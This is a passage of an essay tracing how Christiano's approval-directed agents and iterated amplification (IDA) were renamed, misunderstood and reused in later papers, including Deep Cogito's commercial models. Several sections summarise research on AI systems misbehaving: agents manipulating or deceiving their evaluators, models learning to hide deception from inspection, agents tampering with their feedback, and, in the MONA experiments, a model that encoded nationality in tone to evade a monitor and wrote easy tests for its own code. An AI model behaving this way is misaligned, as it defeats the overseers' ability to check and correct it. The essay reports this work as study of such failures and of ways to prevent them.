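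But the longer name didn't prevent every misunderstanding. Nguyen presented amplification as the step that adds ability and distillation as the step that saves computation. One reader understood from a conversation with Shah that amplification also saves computation, because a learner progresses faster when taught by an amplified system than when copying an unaided person. The reader called this one of the most confusing things about IDA and still wasn't sure they had understood it.

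### What caused the confusion

Christiano would have prevented few of these problems by keeping one name from the beginning. The change of name seems to explain why Rice and the respondent ignored ALBA, and the argument about the letter D could not have happened without two competing names. Nearly all the other problems had different causes.

Sometimes the idea changed and the name stayed the same. Dai kept an outdated picture of A¹ for two years because none of the terms showed how different the agents had become. Nguyen repeated a claim about corrigibility that Christiano no longer believed. A new term might have helped in both cases. Using one name for two things also seems to have caused the confusion over the two forms of HCH and the two meanings of "agent". Nguyen complained that "iterated distillation and amplification" could likewise mean either Christiano's safety agenda or a general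 way of training AI, and used "IDA" only for the agenda.

In other cases the idea itself was unsettled, so better terminology wouldn't have helped. Christiano couldn't complete Dai's sentence about corrigibility because he had only a set of intuitions, including the intuition that a precise definition might exist. Misunderstandings were also harder to detect because neither person could check a reading against a definition. When they discussed the paragraph that Dai had found confusing, Christiano said he believed they were *still* misunderstanding each other.

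Dai complained that Medium didn't arrange replies in a tree and made readers click on each comment to expand it, so it was hard to see what others had asked and how Christiano had answered. Christiano often explained his terms in replies, so this probably made them harder to follow.

Notation could also mislead readers. One participant in Dai's thread couldn't see what many rounds of amplification would achieve that one longer round wouldn't. Christiano used Amplify(X) for a procedure that calls the agent X a limited number of times, so it has to be repeated. The participant had imagined an Amplify(X, n) that could run for any length of time n. Christiano expected that they agreed about "everything other than words", and said he had come to take the difficulty of words more seriously.

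This evidence comes from perhaps a dozen people, some of whom appear repeatedly. Dai, for example, started the thread on corrigibility, corrected Armstrong and asked the question that Leike answered. Nobody surveyed readers, and Dai's figure of 80 per cent was a guess about one paragraph. People who understood the essays had little reason to say so, so the comments may overstate the average reader's difficulty. But people who gave up probably left no comments either. The examples show that misunderstandings could survive years of close reading, but not how common they were or what share of them the renaming caused.

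### The case for renaming

Many of the new terms marked a real change or isolated a problem. When Dai explained how the old picture of A¹ had become obsolete, he dated the change to the introduction of "security amplification" in October 2016. Without a separate term, it would have been harder to explain which version of the scheme had the problem and which had the remedy. Similarly, once Christiano had distinguished ALBA from the general strategy, an objection to ALBA's external memory no longer necessarily applied to the whole approach.

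The names also helped Christiano think. In his reply to Leike, he said that the concept of iterated amplification had narrowed down the possible ways of training aligned AI and made his research "much more concrete much faster". This benefit didn't depend on readers understanding the term.

Christiano could have avoided most of the renaming by waiting to publish until his ideas had settled, but that would also have delayed the criticism. In 2017, Jessica Taylor's *Current thoughts on Paul Christano’s research agenda* assessed his agenda under the name ALBA, and he replied that he expected "many more pivots and adjustments". He offered his March 2018 prize to learn about fatal problems as early as possible, and he admitted in the announcement that he hadn't articulated the ideas clearly. He said afterwards that the entries had helped him clarify his own thinking and shown him where he could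 communicate better.

This defence applies much better to some changes than to others. "Security amplification" isolated a problem, but Christiano replaced "control" with "alignment" largely because other people preferred it, and the method was the same whether it was called IDA or iterated amplification. Even a useful new term helps only readers who learn what it replaced. Christiano often explained this in the essays that introduced the new terms, but someone who began with the ALBA essay or Cotra's summary would not have seen those explanations.

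## Distinctions lost under the standard names, and later usage, 2019–2026

"Iterated amplification" and "IDA" both name a loop. Christiano had earlier used separate terms for the kind of agent the loop should produce, the signal that trains it, the separate problems inside the amplification step, and the safety property that every round must preserve. Some later writers merged these ideas under the standard names, and others coined new terms to separate them again.

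### A kind of agent and a way of training it

An approval-directed agent was originally a design that people might build in various ways. Bootstrapping was Christiano's suggestion for giving such an agent a capable enough overseer. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) still distinguished the two, discussing approval-directed agents as a proposal in its own right and citing Cotra's post for a way to chain them together.

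*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a comparison of safety methods, summarises IDA as a loop. A supervisor becomes more competent by dividing a hard task among weaker AIs, and training then puts this competence back into the AIs. According to the paper, the method "yields an aligned stronger AI". This summary attributes the stronger AI's safety to the loop itself, whereas Christiano had expected it to be safe largely because it was an agent that acts on its overseer's approval.

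Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would resemble the human brain, separated the two ideas again in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). He described Christiano's programme as resting on both the intuition that approval-directed agents are possible and IDA as a set of algorithms for building them. Byrnes had never believed in the algorithms, because his main concern is radically superintelligent AI and he expects systems trained by IDA to be too weak to cause that problem or solve it. But he thought the intuition might have merit, and wanted to free it from its "IDA baggage".

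He began with an argument that Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, had made in 2018. An agent that maximises the output of a utility function can get a high output by editing the function. Designers can prevent this by having the agent evaluate each plan with its current function, which will normally give a low score to a plan to edit it. Similarly, an agent that maximises a person's evaluation can get a high evaluation by deceiving or brainwashing the person. The matching remedy is to have the person evaluate each plan before the agent carries it out. The conference chair may be delighted with a timetable after the system has manipulated her, but she will reject the plan to manipulate her if she considers it beforehand. Demski called the first case the easy problem of wireheading (an agent's seizing control of its own reward) and the second the hard problem.

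Two difficulties remain. An agent may need to evaluate billions or trillions of plans, many in terms that no human understands, so a learned imitation of the person has to do the evaluating. The imitation's judgments may differ from the person's. Relying on it also limits what the agent can do. For example, an agent inventing new nanotechnology will make plans that involve concepts its supervisor has never heard of, and an imitation of the supervisor can't tell whether those plans are any good.

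Byrnes didn't accept Christiano's answers to these difficulties and looked for evidence in human psychology instead. In his example, Alex takes pride in being honest and wants the approval of Hugh, whom he greatly admires and who values honesty. Alex could probably get that approval by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest, but as soon as he considers this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The imagined Hugh evaluates the plan before Alex acts, as Demski's remedy requires. Byrnes attributes the pleasure of pride to what he calls "Approval Reward", a hypothetical part of the brain's innate reward system.

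If Byrnes is right about pride, a generally intelligent agent can have a motive of this kind. But he allowed in a footnote that other motives might outweigh Alex's pride and lead him to deceive Hugh. Under Christiano's rule, nothing can outweigh approval, because the agent takes the action with the highest expected rating. The human case is therefore weaker evidence for an agent that acts only on approval.

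The analogy doesn't solve either of the two difficulties, and Byrnes said he didn't know whether it could lead to a solution. When a commenter asked how anyone would correct an imagined approver who had drifted from what is good, Byrnes replied that he had no plan for alignment and was studying pride only to learn how such a motive works. Another commenter worried that an AI might come to seek the approval of its own copies instead of people's. Byrnes also pointed out that the admired figure could be a cartoon character, who might influence how a string theorist behaves without being able to assess string theory. The supervisor's ignorance would then matter less, but it's still unclear who would notice that a technically obscure plan is dangerous.

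Byrnes's case against IDA is mostly a case against imitation. He referred readers to a separate post, which argues that a system can't learn by imitation how to keep learning. One commenter thought such arguments would also rule out things models had already done, since GPT-5.4 Pro had solved an open problem in mathematics. But that model's training also involved reinforcement learning, so its success is weak evidence about what pure imitation can do. ALBA didn't rely on pure imitation either.

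### Approval and imitation as training signals

ALBA trained each learner to earn high scores from its overseer. In their experiments of October 2018, Christiano and colleagues instead trained the learner to reproduce a team's answers, but they presented this as one design decision among several. They wrote that future work could use imitation learning or have the team define a reward for the learner to maximise.

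The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) makes that decision part of the definition. It describes recursive reward modelling as similar to IDA, except that reward modelling replaces "distilled imitation learning". *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) had avoided this by calling the version that learns from answers "Supervised IDA" and noting that IDA can also use reinforcement learning.

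In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, used two new terms to compare versions of amplification. He used Amp(M) to denote a human answering a question with access to a model, M. In imitative amplification, M learns to give the same answer as Amp(M), while in approval-based amplification it learns to give the answer Amp(M) approves of most. Hubinger treated recursive reward modelling as a third form, in which M maximises a reward function learned from Amp(M)'s feedback.

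| Form | What M approaches with ideal training | Possible advantage | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | HCH, a tree made up only of people | The limit is easier to analyse | M is confined to what such a tree of people could produce |
| Approval-based amplification | A tree of people and models that seek approval | People can recognise good ideas they would not have had | M may learn to fool H with convincing but bad ideas |
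| Recursive reward modelling | A tree of people and models that seek a learned reward | M can learn long-term strategies | Models may compete for control of the final answer |

The second column shows why Hubinger kept the versions apart. Perfect imitation stops changing M only when M already answers as Amp(M) does, and that fixed point is HCH. An argument that HCH is safe would therefore apply to imitative amplification, at least with unlimited data, model size and training time. Approval-based amplification has a different limit. M maximises the approval of a human who consults an earlier model, M′, which maximised the approval of a human who consulted a still earlier one. Showing that this tree is safe would require predicting what all these models do to win approval. Hubinger noted, however, that the limit may again be HCH if H scores an answer by its closeness to what H would have done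 before seeing it.

Approval-based training doesn't guarantee that the resulting agent is approval-directed. A model that earns high ratings in training might be pursuing something else. Hubinger suggested that overseers could check whether the model is myopic, meaning here that it optimizes only for approval of its present answer. He wrote that combining approval-based amplification with this check could produce approval-directed agents. His survey distinguishes the agent from the training signal, as well as one training signal from another.

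The DeepMind paper of November 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, classifies Christiano's work in two ways. Leike and his colleagues consider their own method an instance of a general framework, for which they cite the OpenAI paper of the previous month. But in their chapter on alternatives, they cite the same paper as an example of "imitating expert reasoning". They illustrate this with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert would ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year, and how long shops store them, and a model could learn to reason in the same way. Under recursive reward modelling, people would only have to evaluate the final answer, with help from other agents.

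Leike and his colleagues therefore cite the OpenAI paper both for the whole family of methods and for one member of it. They had grounds for both uses, since the paper defined a broad method and tested a narrow version. But anyone who reads only the chapter on alternatives will conclude that recursive reward modelling competes with Christiano's approach.

Approval appears in a third place in their classification. Under "myopic reinforcement learning", they discuss agents that maximise only the reward for the present step, and suggest using them as building blocks for iterated amplification. ALBA's learners were agents of this kind. The paper's examples are TAMER and COACH, two families of algorithms that learn from human feedback on individual actions. The paper cites a 2017 essay by Christiano on the alignment problem in general, but not his 2014 essay on approval-directed agents. TAMER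 dates from 2008, so machine-learning researchers had an older source for approval-based training than Christiano's essay.

### One step and the whole loop

In October 2016 "capability amplification" meant the problem of making a weak agent stronger, which was one part of a larger scheme. Dividing up a task was one way to solve that problem. Several later papers reduce the whole scheme to task division. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) classifies the October 2018 paper under "Task Decomposition". *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) states that decomposition "underpins" iterated distillation and amplification, though elsewhere it lists iterated amplification as a way to extend human judgment. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) keeps the connection to training, describing iterated amplification as building a training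 signal for a hard question from the answers to easier ones.

Reducing IDA to task decomposition matters when people compare methods. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using experts who can each rule out some wrong answers in their own field, and distinguishes this from "iterated amplification/IDA" on the grounds that it also works for tasks that are hard to decompose. The contrast is fair for the October 2018 experiments but less clear for the framework, because the amplification step in ALBA ran a single agent for longer with a memory, and Christiano later allowed any procedure that makes an agent more capable.

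The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) blurs the boundary between amplification and distillation. It uses Cotra's notation, but in its account the collaboration between H and the copies of A[0] leads directly to A[1], and it calls this "the amplification step". In Cotra's post, distillation produced A[1]. The survey's version merges the slow overseer (B¹ in ALBA) with its fast successor (A²).

The chapter on iterated amplification in an online textbook from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA preserves these distinctions better. It explains capability, reliability and security amplification separately, citing Christiano's 2016 essays for them. It describes task decomposition as common but not required, since people can also amplify an overseer by adding experts or AI assistants.

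The textbook leaves out some of the original reasoning, though. It suggests giving a patient's symptoms to three instances of the same language model and accepting a diagnosis that at least two of them support. This works against random errors, but if a particular description of the symptoms misleads the model, it may mislead all three instances. Christiano had introduced security amplification for cases like this. The textbook defines it as making harmful inputs extremely hard to find, and compares it to adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it fail. Christiano proposed combining agents so that none of them had to read the whole dangerous input.

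The chapter also describes distillation as compressing a large "teacher" network into a small "student" that copies its output probabilities. This is the ordinary machine-learning meaning, which never quite fitted ALBA and leaves no role for approval. The textbook explains "iterated amplification" and "iterated distillation and amplification" separately. The first consists of initial training, amplification, retraining and repetition. The second adds distillation, although the retraining in the first already serves much the same purpose. A student could reasonably conclude that these are two methods, although both terms originally referred to the same one.

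### A loop that preserves safety and any loop that adds capability

Cotra and Christiano both wanted amplification and distillation to preserve alignment or a similar safety property. Without this condition, the loop is a general method for improving a system: use extra computation to get better answers, train the system to give those answers directly, and repeat.

Later texts disagree about whether preserving alignment is a condition of the method or a result of it. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) treats it as a result, crediting iterated amplification with constructing strong AIs "directly with integrated alignment". The French textbook lists the requirement that both steps preserve alignment first under "Limitations and Criticisms". *AI Alignment* cites Gato, a DeepMind network that learned to do the work of many specialist systems, as evidence that distillation is feasible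 with present methods, but notes that Gato has no safe way to maintain alignment. It calls for research on "alignment-preserving IDA methods", a qualifier that would be redundant under Cotra's definition, which already includes the condition.

Hubinger restored the distinction by pairing each form of amplification with a second component, so in his scheme "amplification" alone does not imply safety. In one proposal, Amp(M) periodically inspects M for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. In others, M is also trained to pass such inspections. This training could steer M away from deception early, but it could also teach M to hide the behaviour they are meant to detect.

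The condition is absent from the best-known commercial use of the name. On 8 April 2025 the start-up Deep Cogito released five open language models that it had trained with "Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA)". Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) calls IDA "an alignment strategy which is not upper bounded by overseer intelligence" and gives it two steps:

1. Amplification uses more computation to reach a better solution, for example by having the model reason at length, check its answers or produce several and choose among them.
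2. Distillation trains the model to reach the improved solution without the extra computation.

Deep Cogito's amplification step involves no human, and neither amplification nor distillation has to preserve anything except the improvement. Suppose the conference system drafts 50 timetables and selects the one most likely to score well in the satisfaction survey. If that timetable is selected because it schedules the dullest speakers while everyone is at lunch, distillation will teach the system to produce such timetables without the search. In Christiano's version, an overseer more capable than the learner is supposed to notice this. Deep Cogito presented the overseer mainly as a limit on intelligence that the loop would remove.

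The evidence in the announcement also concerns capability. Deep Cogito reported that its largest model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed Meta's 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 model, and that a small team had developed the models in about 75 days. The benchmarks covered general ability and the use of software tools, and none tested whether the models kept any safety property from one round to the next.

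A second announcement, Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025), introduced four models of up to 671 billion parameters on 31 July. The company reported that the largest used reasoning chains 60 per cent shorter than those of DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese model, because it had learned to anticipate the results of its own reasoning. This is good evidence that distillation can save computation. Deep Cogito now acknowledged the need for techniques to "reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than humans", but did not make such supervision a condition for continuing the loop.

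Deep Cogito had some precedent for using the name so broadly. Christiano had illustrated the loop with AlphaGo Zero, which has no human overseer, and Leike had counted even AlphaGo as amplification. But Christiano thought that AlphaGo's kind of search would not preserve alignment if people used it to pursue simple goals in the real world. The precedent supports calling Deep Cogito's method "iterated distillation and amplification" much better than it supports calling it an "alignment strategy".

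Press coverage moved still further from the original purpose. In VentureBeat's *New open source AI company Deep Cogito releases first models*, IDA is a "feedback loop for capability growth", and the company's founder, Drishan Arora, describes it as a novel alternative to training on human feedback, although the name was seven years old by then. Clay-Atlas (2025), a personal blog, did trace the method to the October 2018 paper.

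### Approval-based training and the 2014 essay

While "IDA" was spreading, a few researchers kept working on approval-directed agents under the original name. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) cites the 2014 essay and calls its method an instance of approval-direction. The paper studies agents that can interfere with the feedback that trains them.

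Their central case closely resembles Christiano's example of an action that raises all of Hugh's ratings. An ordinary learner gets feedback only on the action it just took, so the inflated rating can teach it to prefer that action. In decoupled approval, the agent picks two actions independently, carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other. The inflation then raises the average ratings of all actions equally, so the agent learns to prefer the one that the overseer honestly rates highest.

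Uesato and colleagues proved that, for one standard learning method, tampering of this kind doesn't change the average direction of learning. In a simulated 3D environment, standard agents tampered with their feedback, while decoupled agents avoided tampering and still performed the task well. The proof assumes that tampering changes all ratings by the same amount, and the researchers acknowledged that many realistic kinds of tampering don't. The proof doesn't cover an agent that brainwashes its overseer into approving of the brainwashing, which was also the gap in Christiano's original argument.

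Just over four years later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, addressed strategies that take several steps. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it. Under MONA, the agent takes the action with the highest

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still act with foresight, but the foresight has to be the overseer's.

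In one experiment, a language model had to decide on loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same income and expenses favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found nothing. With MONA, the decisions did not depend on nationality. In another experiment, the model wrote tests for its own code. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests, while with MONA it scored lower in training but wrote better code.

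The benefit disappeared when approval depended on results. When the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate in the loan experiment with the decision that a fixed copy of the model actually reached, the hidden signals returned. This supports a detail of Christiano's December 2014 definition, in which Hugh rates an action on the assumption that nobody carries it out. MONA also has the drawback Christiano accepted in 2014, that an agent won't learn brilliant strategies its overseer can't appreciate, and it doesn't help with a single deceptive action. Farquhar and colleagues presented it as preparation for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025.

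MONA cites the 2014 essay as setting out "a similar conceptual target", but it does not cite the October 2018 paper or the ALBA essay. ALBA is arguably the closer precursor, since its learners also maximised only their present score and depended on their overseers for foresight.

### Sources cited in twelve papers

The table below covers twelve papers from May 2018 to October 2026. They are a convenience sample from searches for work on scalable oversight, iterated amplification and approval-based training, and the selection favored surveys and recent papers. The proportions in the table are therefore not evidence about the wider literature. The last column gives the source that each paper cites where it introduces Christiano's idea, though the paper may cite other essays elsewhere.

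| Date | Paper | Name used | Source cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | *AGI Safety Literature Review* | approval-directed agents | 2014 and 2015 essays; Cotra's post |
| June 2019 | *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* | supervised IDA | October 2018 paper |
| November 2020 | Uesato and colleagues | approval-direction | 2014 essay |
| September 2023 | *Large Language Model Alignment* | IDA | October 2018 paper |
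| October 2023 | *AI Alignment* | IDA | October 2018 paper |
| January 2025 | Farquhar and colleagues | approval-directed agents | 2014 essay |
| February 2025 | *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* | task decomposition | October 2018 paper |
| March 2025 | *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* | iterated amplification (IA) | October 2018 paper |
| October 2025 | *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* | iterated amplification/IDA | October 2018 paper |
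| October 2025 | *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* | iterated distillation and amplification | October 2018 paper |
| September 2026 | *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* | iterated amplification | October 2018 paper |
| October 2026 | *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* | both standard names | October 2018 paper |

In this sample, the three papers that discuss approval cite the 2014 essay, and the nine that discuss the loop or its decomposition of tasks cite the October 2018 paper. Publication date doesn't explain the difference, since MONA, one of the three, appeared in the same year as four of the nine.

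Six of those nine use "IDA" or the full phrase, though neither appears in OpenAI's October 2018 paper. This is understandable, because researchers usually prefer to cite a formal paper over a guest blog post. But readers who follow the citation will find no mention of Cotra or of Christiano's essays on the method. Of the twelve papers, only the one from May 2018 cites Cotra at this point, and it was written before the OpenAI paper existed.
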